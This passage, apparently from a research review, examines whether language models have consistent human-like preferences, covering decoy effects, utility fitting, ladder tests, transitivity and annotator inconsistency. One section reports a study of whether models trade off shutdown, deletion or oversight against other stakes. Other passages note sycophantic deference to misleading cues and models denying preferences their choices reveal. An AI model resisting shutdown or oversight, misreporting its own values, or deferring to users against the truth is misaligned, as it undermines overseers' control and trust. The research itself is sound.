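This doesn't show that the twins were free of a human weakness. They chose the target far more often than people did across the experiment as a whole, and a decoy can't raise a product's share much when the model already strongly prefers it. The backward compromise effect is also less odd than it sounds, because regularity forbids only a rise in the target's share. The twins were also predicting what particular people would choose, which is a different task from choosing for themselves.

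The GPT-4 recruiter and the twins also faced different kinds of choice. The two serious candidates for the nursing job were designed to be nearly equal, so a small influence could decide between them. Familiarity may matter too, because the hiring experiment used a layout found in many published papers, while Peng and colleagues used new products.

The same team found direct evidence that familiarity matters when they tested default effects, in which people tend to stay with whatever option they already have. The twins showed a strong default effect on the original wording of a well-known organ donation question, while people showed none. When enrollment was the default, 88% of the twins remained donors, compared with 61% of the people. On a slightly altered question about green energy, people showed a strong default effect and the twins didn't show a significant one. Peng and colleagues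 suspect that the twins reproduced the published result on the organ donation question. The same suspicion applies to the reversal experiment, since choosing and pricing a P-bet and a $-bet is one of the best-known tasks in the psychology of decisions.

An agent that shops for someone has to decide how much extra to spend on quality, even without a decoy. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 pairs of hotel rooms to choose between. The rooms differed in price, view, floor and other features. The researchers worked out from each model's choices how much more it would pay on the user's behalf for a better view or a refundable booking.

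The larger models were generally willing to pay more than hotel guests in an earlier study. They would pay even more when given a record of expensive past stays or told that the user was a business traveler, and less when the past stays were cheap or the user was a student. A good assistant should respond to such information, so these shifts aren't evidence of unstable preferences. The smaller models tended to choose whichever room came first, and some of their answers implied that they preferred to pay more for the same room.

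### Do better models become more human or more rational?

In the reversal experiment, more reasoning made models more consistent. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, report what looks like the opposite trend across generations of models. They asked twelve models 16 questions from the psychological literature, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences and ten were about beliefs, such as how to update a probability after new evidence. The researchers classed each answer as rational, irrational in the way most people are, or neither.

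One question about preferences comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper introducing prospect theory. A person receives $1,000 and chooses between an even chance of $1,000 more and a certain $500 more. The same person then receives $2,000 and chooses between an even chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500. Both problems offer the same final outcomes, a certain $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the certain option in the first problem and the gamble in the second. The models were given both problems in a single prompt, so this test avoids the weakness of comparing answers from separate calls.

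These are the shares of human-like answers from the four largest recent models in the study:

| Preference question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing safe with gains, gambling with losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Misjudging the weight of probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judging a decision apart from the rest of one's money | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
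| Avoiding bets with unknown odds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Extra impatience about the near future | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. Older and smaller models made more mistakes on these questions than newer, larger ones, but they answered preference questions rationally more often. For example, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four.

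Newer models gave significantly more human-like answers about preferences, but the increase with model size wasn't statistically significant, and most of the sizes are unofficial estimates. There were only six preference questions, so one or two unusual results could greatly affect the findings. The four models in the table disagree sharply on most of these questions, so "more human-like" doesn't mean that they share a human set of preferences.

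Telling the models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility increased rational answers about preferences by only 4.3%. But when Bini and colleagues added a summary of prospect theory and told the models to avoid the mistakes it describes, rational answers to three questions based on that theory fell by about 29%. Describing a human bias to these models seems to have made them more likely to reproduce it.

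All twelve models date from 2022 to 2024. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models, including several trained to reason at length before answering, and 360 people. Participants chose between gambles presented in different orders, as gains or losses, and with or without a request for an explanation. The paper then compared each model's choices with those of an agent who always picks the higher expected payoff.

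Three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations with this agent between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for people was 0.14, partly because the researchers had chosen gambles where people tend to depart from expected value.

The conversational models didn't closely match people either. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched human choices best, with a correlation of only 0.42. The conversational models were strongly affected by the order of the gambles and by whether the gambles were described as gains or losses, while people and reasoning models were affected much less. A model can therefore be inconsistent in ways that aren't human-like, and an average that combines these with human-like inconsistencies can make the model look more human than it is.

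The models' choices also depended on how the odds were presented. In some trials, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, so that a 70% chance of $100 became a run of wins and losses. Every leading model moved away from expected value and toward human choices. The change was modest for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and large for the conversational models. Most of the smaller reasoning models with public weights also shifted a great deal, though they had followed expected value well when the odds were stated. Multiplying a prize by its probability is easy when the prompt gives both numbers, so part of what looks like a stable preference may depend on having them.

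These results conflict less with those of Bini and colleagues than they seem to, because the two teams tested different generations of models and used different standards. In the $1,000 and $2,000 problems, the certain option and the gamble have the same expected value, so an agent that cares only about expected payoff could play safe in one problem and gamble in the other without breaking its own rule. Bini and colleagues would class those answers as human-like, but the same answers would pass a test based on expected payoff. Ge and colleagues also started from only three pairs of gambles and never asked for prices, so they couldn't have detected a classic reversal.

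The experiments suggest that models are most likely to show human patterns when expected value doesn't determine the answer. P-bets and $-bets are often nearly tied, as were the nursing candidates. In such cases a model has to choose on some other basis, which may come from the wording of the question or the other options. When one gamble is clearly worth more, recent models usually choose it. The reversal experiment can test this explanation because its pairs ranged from near ties to modest differences in expected value. If the explanation is right, reversals should become rarer as that difference grows.

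### Human effects found in models

| Effect in people | Result in models |
|---|---|
| Choosing the P-bet but pricing the $-bet higher | Appears in the 2026 reversal experiment, less often with more reasoning |
| Valuing things differently alone and side by side | Appears in Marks and Vollberg, with much sharper curves than people show |
| Avoiding bets with unknown odds | Appears in all four of the large models from 2023 and 2024 |
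| Playing safe with gains and gambling with losses | Appears in three of those four; leading reasoning models are barely affected by gain or loss wording |
| Attraction effect | Appears in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as recruiters; absent in digital twins |
| Default effect | Appears in digital twins with a famous question; not significant with an altered one |
| Loss aversion in choices | Varies among older models; weak or absent in Marks and Vollberg |
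| Compromise effect | Signs of it in GPT-4; runs the other way in digital twins |
| Rating gains and losses about equally | Gains rated more strongly when judged alone; no consistent difference when compared |

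## Tests of whether one utility function fits a model's choices

The experiments with bets and decoys each tested for a particular human mistake. Other researchers ask a model to make thousands of choices on many subjects, then check whether a single utility function could have produced them.

### From forced choices to a utility function

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They drew the pairs from 500 short descriptions of events, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

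They then fitted a random utility model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If one outcome averages 1 and another averages 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 92% of the time.

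There are 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues used about 9,000 of them to estimate a μ and a σ for every outcome, then predicted the model's majority choice on other pairs. For GPT-4o, 92.0% of these predictions were right. When they applied the same procedure to an artificial chooser that answered at random, 50.3% were right.

They also looked for cycles among sets of three outcomes, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

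Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent values emerge as models scale up. They measured scale by each model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that the accuracy of the fitted utilities correlated with that score at 0.76. Models with higher scores also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

A model that answered at random wouldn't show these regularities. But many of the pairs are easy. Almost any sensible ranking puts a kayak above an asteroid strike, so a utility function can predict most random pairs correctly even if it fails on options that are close in value, where human preference reversals mostly occur.

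### What stayed the same when the wording changed

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the prompt altered the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request, and replaced the labels A and B with colors or numbers. They also put the questions after long records of software engineering work. The utilities from the different versions were strongly correlated. But a correlation across hundreds of outcomes depends mostly on the large differences in utility, so it could stay high even if many pairs of outcomes with similar utilities switched order.

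The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had no clear favorite, it often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always picking one letter is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. They averaged the answers across both orders, which turns such answers into an even split. The fitted utilities then predicted other choices better.

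That is a reasonable way to estimate a ranking, but it removes an order effect that would matter in use. An assistant that sees the car and the money only once will choose between them based on their order.

Every version of the prompt still asked for a choice between two outcomes rather than a price or a rating, so the checks couldn't detect the conflict between choosing and pricing that appeared in the 2026 reversal experiment. In the paper's one contrast between ways of asking, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although models deny ranking lives by country when asked directly. The denial may be a trained answer to a sensitive question. If so, the choices and the direct answers don't reflect the same ranking.

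### Ladders of better outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether these preferences persist when an outcome improves. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They expanded outcomes from the earlier study into seven-step scales, each with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above. They compared every step with the same 30 alternatives.

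The researchers' group, the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory Lab, shows one of these ladders in its slides, MINT's *Incoherent Values?*. Here it is next to two invented curves that Ajayi and colleagues use to explain the scoring. The percentages are how often a model chooses each step over one fixed alternative:

| Step | A human feels this for ten minutes | Curve that passes | Curve that fails |
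|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A faint flicker of contentment | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | Slight pleasantness | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | Mild, low-key happiness | 35% | 35% |
| 4 | Happiness (the original outcome) | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | Notably strong happiness | 65% | 48% |
| 6 | Happiness equal to their happiest moment | 75% | 75% |
| 7 | Happiness more intense than ever before | 90% | 90% |

A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next. The second curve fails because it drops two points at step 5. In the real experiment, the smallest possible drop was normally five points, since the researchers asked each question 20 times.

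GLM-4.5 Hybrid showed one real failure when it compared the levels of happiness on this ladder with saving one alligator from death. It was less likely to choose ordinary happiness over the alligator than to choose mild happiness over it. It was also less likely to choose the most intense happiness than the level just below it.

Each model produced 3,000 curves, one for each pairing of 100 ladders with 30 alternatives. Across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting, an average of 59.5% of the curves never fell. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one an average of 97.3% of the time, excluding the one base model, which did not take this test.

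| Model | Curves that never fell, reasoning off | Curves that never fell, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 60.0% | Not tested |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | Not tested |
| Mistral Small | Not tested | 59.8% |
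| GLM-4.5 base model | 10.1% | Not tested |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a great deal and two of the others slightly, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with it. Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full-size GPT-5.4 at both reasoning settings, and the small Llama and Ministral models did about as well as GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale. However, they measured scale mainly by size within one model family, while the earlier study used exam scores across many models.

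### How strict the test is

A curve can fail the test by chance. Suppose a model's true probabilities match the passing curve above, and each of its 20 answers at a step is an independent draw. The observed curve would still fall at some point about 60% of the time. If the answers did vary this way, an average of 59.5% would be no evidence of incoherence.

But Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer. Repeated answers to the same prompt should then be nearly identical, and they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. So chance variation between answers probably explains much less of the failure rate than this calculation suggests. Ajayi and colleagues also define checks for chance variation, such as counting only statistically significant falls, but report no results from them.

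Another problem is that flat curves pass the test. If a model prefers the fixed alternative to all seven steps every time, its curve stays at zero and never falls. Claude Opus 4.6's curves were notably flat. With reasoning on, 80.1% of them never fell, but only 58.0% showed a significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed without clearly rising. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the share of curves that never fell but lowered the share with a significant upward trend. Some of the apparent gain from reasoning may come from flatter curves.

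A fall in the choice rate from step 4 to step 5 shows a preference cycle only if the model usually chooses step 4 over the alternative, the alternative over step 5, and step 5 over step 4. A model that chooses step 4 over the alternative 90% of the time and step 5 over it 80% of the time still usually prefers both steps to the alternative, so these choices don't form a cycle.

The ladders may cause some of the falls. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, people revised 35, and GPT-5.5 checked all 146 candidates. The final 100 include only ladders that GPT-5.5 put in exactly the right order, which helps explain why other models also ordered them so well. One check tested whether each step changed only the intended property. Nine ladders clearly passed, 22 clearly failed, and the researchers treated the 115 inconclusive ones as acceptable. Steps can add other details, as when the top step of the happiness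 ladder also mentions laughter and tears.

Ajayi and colleagues used several other measures, which gave a more favorable picture:

| Measure | Average result | What a high score establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of two steps | 97.3% correct | The model can tell which step is better |
| Curve never falls | 59.5% of curves | No step did worse than the one below it, though the curve may be flat |
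| Fit to the closest one-way curve | R² of 0.93 | The win rates lie close to a steadily rising or falling curve |
| Trend test | Significant in 77.2% of curves | Better steps tend to win more often |
| Prediction of held-out choices | AUC of 0.92, or 0.66 with the steps shuffled | Knowing the step helps to predict new choices |

For the last measure, they fitted this formula to 80% of the comparisons on each ladder and tested it on the rest:

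log-odds of choosing the ladder option = α + β(t − 4) + γ

Here t is the step, β is the gain from moving up one step, and γ depends on the fixed alternative. The AUC is the chance that the formula gives a higher probability to a case where the model chose the ladder option than to one where it didn't. In comparisons with the fixed alternatives, the shuffle changes only the steps, so the 0.66 reflects how easy some alternatives are to beat.

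This formula is a simple noisy utility function in which each step up adds the same amount of utility. Its success supports part of the earlier study's conclusion, namely that one scale can predict most of a model's choices. The falling curves show that the scale fails to predict some choices, including ones where the model can identify the better step.

The base model's 10.1% is especially hard to interpret because the researchers scored it from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, not from repeated answers. These probabilities are rarely exactly equal, so a curve can fail because of a fall too small to show up in repeated answers. The paper is also unclear about what went wrong. Its appendix describes a strong trend in the wrong direction, but its trend test, which detects only rising curves, was significant 87.4% of the time. Without the base model, the average share of curves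 that never fell is 62.8%.

### Differences between kinds of value

With reasoning off, models did worst on ladders about personal freedom (38%) and religion (40%), and best on those about life and species (68%). With reasoning on, the figures were 39%, 43% and 89%. Ajayi and colleagues argue that random noise would affect all categories equally, and that models may be reproducing real disagreements about freedom and religion in their training text.

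The evidence for that is thin. Only one ladder was about religion, three were about personal freedom and four were about life and species. On religion, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43% without reasoning (13 of 30 curves) and 47% with it (14 of 30). Noise can also differ between categories. It causes more falls when the steps are hard to tell apart or the alternatives are close in value, and a single badly written ladder could make a whole category look incoherent.

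### Tradeoffs about shutdown and resources

A ladder improves one thing at a time, so it can't show how much of something else a model would give up to get it. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested tradeoffs that concern AI systems themselves. Their scenarios involved losing computing hardware, restrictions on capabilities, shutdown, deletion, oversight and time for leisure. They varied each scenario's intensity and checked whether the model's choices changed. A model with a fixed tradeoff weight should accept the tradeoff up to some point and refuse it beyond that.

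They tested eight models, which gave 48 combinations of model and scenario type:

| Result | Share of the 48 combinations |
|---|---|
| Intensity had a significant effect on choices | 47.9% |
| The model switched within the range tested | 31.3% |
| Choices showed a meaningfully coherent preference | 10.4% |
| Choices showed no detectable tradeoff | 54.2% |
| Choices changed in an unstable way | 45.8% |

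Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current systems lack unified preferences. The unstable changes in the models' choices support this better than the absence of tradeoffs does. A model that accepts shutdown whatever the stakes shows no tradeoff, but a utility function that gives the model's survival no weight would fit those choices perfectly. A model whose switching point lies outside the range tested would also show no tradeoff, and a utility function would fit its choices too.

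### Cycles among gambles

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) looked for cycles among options close in value. They gave ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 sets of five gambles from experiments on people. In one set, the gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with the prize falling a little each time the odds improved. Each model chose between the gambles in every pair, in both orders and in six formats, for a total of 60,000 choices.

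Song and colleagues tested two versions of transitivity. The weaker-sounding one, weak stochastic transitivity, concerns majority choices. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least half the time. The other is a mixture model, which lets the chooser draw a new ranking for every question, as long as each ranking is transitive. For five or fewer options, the mixture model requires that for any three of them

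P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Only 11 of 600 tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity. In ten of these, the choices violated the mixture model. All 11 came from model versions trained to chat or follow instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the prompt gave the odds as percentages and the prizes with a dollar sign.

However, passing the mixture test doesn't require a stable ranking. Suppose a model is equally likely to use each of these rankings whenever it answers:

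1. A, then B, then C
2. B, then C, then A
3. C, then A, then B

If a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, its majority choices form a cycle, but it still passes the test. The test adds the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C, then subtracts the probability of choosing A over C. The result is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the highest value allowed. A model that built a new ranking for each question could pass this test every time.

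A model with no preference could pass both tests. If it always chose the first gamble on the page, combining the two orders would make every pair a 50–50 split, which breaks neither rule. This might be one reason the base models had no violations, although the study doesn't establish it. Random choice probabilities would rarely pass, so the results still rule out many kinds of disorder.

### What models report and what they choose

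Researchers also compare a model's stated preferences with its revealed preferences, which they infer from its decisions. Studies differ on whether a choice between two imaginary outcomes counts as stated or revealed. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by making models carry out the tasks they choose, so their choices have consequences. All 20 models in that study had similar preferences and favored questions about explaining concepts and troubleshooting, but this similarity doesn't show whether each model's choices are consistent.

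In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions of principle, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then gave them specific cases, such as a self-driving car that must either hit five pedestrians or swerve into one. The probability that a model followed a given principle differed between the general question and the specific cases by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

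Many of these shifts aren't contradictions, because the questions weren't equivalent. One general question asked whether people value looks over money in a partner, while the matching case asked the model to choose between two women as a man called Peter. Most people could value looks over money even if Peter would choose the richer woman, so a model can give both answers consistently. In one version of the car problem, swerving killed two people instead of one, which is a good reason to answer differently.

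*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) made a more careful comparison using medical decisions. A model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate session, it estimated the probability that the patient was ill. The researchers then worked out which utilities would best explain its decisions.

For example, suppose a model assigns a 20% probability to illness. If missing an illness is five times as bad as a false alarm, ruling illness out has an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1 and diagnosing it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the model should diagnose. If missing an illness is only three times as bad, the expected loss from ruling it out falls to 0.6, so the model should rule it out. The model's decisions at many different probabilities narrow down the ratio between the two losses.

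GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout stated in general terms what costs they would use, but those costs matched only 24% to 58% of their decisions. The costs that Yamin and colleagues inferred matched 61% to 82%. The comparison favors the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they used to test them. Some models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to match with fitted costs. Even so, asking a model how it weighs errors seems to be a poor way to find out.

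### Why a good fit does not rule out construction

A person or model can construct preferences and still be consistent within one kind of question. Suppose a chooser gives probability more weight when choosing between gambles than when pricing them, as in the contingent weighting model. Given 100 gambles, the chooser would make all 4,950 pairwise choices without a cycle, and a utility function fitted to some of those choices would predict the rest. The chooser's prices would also rank the gambles consistently, but in a different order, and someone who looked only at the choices could not detect the difference.

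Holding out some of the choices doesn't solve this, because the held-out choices come from the same kind of question. Asking each question many times doesn't solve it either. Both checks show only that the weights are stable while the format stays the same. People can be consistent in this way too, as when they gave prices that were sensibly proportioned to each other but started from an arbitrary number.

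Models did something like this in the medical decisions. When Yamin and colleagues added each model's own probability estimate to the prompt, the models deferred less and became more consistent, and their decisions implied a different tradeoff between errors and deferrals. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, 74.6% of decisions matched the inferred tradeoff without the estimate, and 100% matched the new one once it was added. A researcher who saw only the second set of decisions would conclude that GPT-5 had a fixed tradeoff, but the first set implied a different one.

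Alternatively, the model may not have used its stated probability when it first made the decisions. Adding the number would then have changed its beliefs rather than how it weighed the outcomes. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors in the estimates made little difference to the inferred costs, but a consistent gap between the probability a model reports and the one it acts on could still affect them.

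*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices about risk met the conditions for a stable utility function within limits, but that their preferences changed with how the options were presented.

A better test would fit a utility function to one kind of question and use it, unchanged, to predict answers to another. Mazeika and colleagues did a version of this by comparing utilities from the forced choices with answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. That is good evidence that the utilities carry over to some extent, but in both tasks the model picks a favorite. Predicting the prices a model would set, or what it would give up while carrying out a task, would be harder. Human preferences are most clearly inconsistent when choices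 are compared with responses like these.

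## Where a model's inconsistency comes from

A model's inconsistency could come from human text, from the human judgments used in post-training, or from causes unrelated to people. Researchers can't easily tell these sources apart by testing finished models. To trace a cause, they have to change something about the training and see whether the inconsistency changes too.

### Swapping the training data

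Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, which are collections of requests paired with good responses. Flan, the dataset T5's developers had used, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Tulu-2, the one used for OLMo, consists of conversations. Itzhak and colleagues trained each model on each dataset, which they call cross-tuning, and repeated all four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples.

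They then measured 32 biases, each by comparing the model's answer to a neutral prompt with its answer to one designed to trigger the bias. To test anchoring, for instance, they asked the model what allocation level it would choose, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

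If the instruction data caused the biases, models that shared a dataset should have had similar scores. In fact, the closer resemblance was between models that shared a base model:

| How the models are grouped | Silhouette score, 32 biases | Silhouette score, individual scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

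A silhouette score near 1 means each model is far closer to its own group than to the other, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. Even the best score here is low. Two models with different base models were, on average, only about 12% farther apart than two that shared a base model. So the base model predicts a model's biases better than the instruction data does, but not well. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on shared datasets showed the same pattern.

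The experiment also can't separate the effect of human writing from other features of the base model, because T5 and OLMo differ in size and architecture as well as in training text. Isolating that effect would require training the same model from scratch on two different bodies of text, which Itzhak and colleagues ruled out as too expensive. Many of the 32 biases, such as stereotyping, also have little to do with preferences.

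### How tuning can strengthen a bias that began earlier

An earlier paper from the same group seems to point the other way. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, which is training on data like Flan or Tulu-2. One test used two choices adapted from Kahneman and Tversky:

1. A 20% chance of $4,000, or a 25% chance of $3,000
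2. An 80% chance of $4,000, or $3,000 for certain

The second choice is the first with both chances multiplied by four, so an agent that maximizes expected utility should pick the same prize both times. If u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000), then 0.25 × u(3,000) is greater than 0.2 × u(4,000). People tend to take the certain $3,000 but go for the $4,000 when both options are risky. This is the certainty effect. Its score is the share of $3,000 choices in the second problem minus the share in the first. The decoy scores likewise measure how much a decoy raised the target's share:

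| Model | Certainty effect | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheap target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 0.67 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

The certainty effect was stronger in the tuned version of all three families. Five of the six decoy scores also rose, but some only went from negative to about zero, and Flan-T5's score fell when the target was expensive. Some of the difference between base and tuned models could come from the scoring, because the researchers scored base models by the probability they gave to each possible answer and tuned models by the text they wrote.

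Post-training can weaken biases too. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which intuitive errors made by earlier GPT models shrank or disappeared in ChatGPT.

The two papers by Itzhak's group are compatible because they make different comparisons. The 2023 paper compares models before and after tuning, while the 2025 paper compares tuned models with each other. Tuning on either dataset tended to strengthen the certainty effect in T5 and reverse it in OLMo, so the first comparison would show that tuning matters and the second that the base model matters. With their original instruction data, T5's score rose from 0.09 to 0.17 and OLMo's fell from 0.00 to −0.13. Most versions tuned on the other model's data moved in the same direction as the version of the same base model tuned on its original data.

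Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which tuning brings out, but nobody has observed this bias directly. OLMo scored zero before tuning, and nobody could have predicted from that score whether it would rise or fall.

A study that followed one model through its training gives a more detailed picture. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, looked for questions to which a model keeps giving the same answer when many would do. Asked for a random popular butterfly, a tuned version of Olmo 3 said "Monarch" every time. It also did so in 93% of reworded versions, such as a request for a butterfly to put on a birthday invitation. Asked for a random number, it said 42 in 73% of cases, but in only 13% of the reworded ones. Vo and colleagues call the first kind of bias deep and the second shallow. They measured both with 4,442 questions:

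| Stage of training | Questions with a deep bias | Questions with a shallow bias |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the deep bias existed before post-training, which mainly added shallow bias: answers that look firm under one wording but change under another. Constructed preferences would produce the same pattern. But a question counted as biased only if the model gave one answer more than 65% of the time. A base model whose answers varied would score low on both kinds of bias, even if its answers also shifted with the wording. Some of the growth in shallow bias may therefore only mean that post-training made the model give the same answer more often. Choosing a butterfly also doesn't involve a tradeoff.

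Post-training seems to be the main source of some kinds of inconsistency. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted the multiple-choice questions that a model got right normally but wrong when given a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. In four of five model families, the base model's count was between 0.2% and 4% of the tuned version's. In the fifth, Qwen 2.5, the base model's count was about one and a half times the tuned version's. This might be because Qwen 2.5's developers had used earlier tuned models to filter its training text and write some of it, but Gupta and colleagues couldn't test this.

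These questions had correct answers, so they don't measure preferences. Still, a model's inconsistencies can have different origins. Post-training could easily teach a model to defer to a user's suggestion, while a preference for guaranteed money may come from the ordinary writing it was trained on.

Post-training may also improve consistency a little. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) inferred the values of models in five families from brief decisions about everyday dilemmas, and again from the order of the arguments in longer answers. The two sets of values were only weakly correlated, but the correlation was modestly stronger in tuned models than in base models.

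### How consistent the annotators are

Human judgments could also add inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for annotators who contradicted themselves, counting a conflict when one person's scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The study found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM, where people scored answers from AI models, and in 240 of 673 pairs (36%) in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were.

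These figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 conflicts in PRISM involved the same answer, so in the rest the annotator may just have liked one answer better. PluriHarms included pairs in which one prompt was more harmful than the other. When the two prompts were equivalent, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points.

Some of the remaining conflicts are hard to excuse. One annotator saw the prompt "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to an equivalent request worded differently.

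Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which identical answers from the same model received conflicting scores. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, like the scores for the greeting, and 14 to be constructed preferences. In one of the 14, an annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind. To sort the cases, the researchers relied on their own view of which exchanges someone could plausibly care about.

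In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half. Unlike random errors, a systematic difference like this does not average out over many annotators. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

This may be partly because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict herself. The consistent group will therefore tend to include the harshest raters. The flips show that the verdicts depend on whose ratings count, but they don't show that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

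Reward models often learn from comparisons instead of scores, and people change their minds about comparisons too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators repeated 75 comparisons in a second session and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Switching to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, so not every change was a reversal.

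### Rating answers and ranking them

The classic reversal experiments compared choices with prices. The nearest equivalent in AI training compares rankings, in which an annotator picks the better of two answers, with ratings, in which each answer gets its own score. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both rankings and seven-point ratings of the same answers from people and from GPT-3.5.

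| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and rankings agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One method gives a tie and the other doesn't | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| They favor opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and rankings disagreed nearly 60% of the time, mostly because of ties. When both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time for people and slightly more often for GPT-3.5. The human ratings and rankings may also have come from different people, so some of the human reversals could be ordinary disagreement between people.

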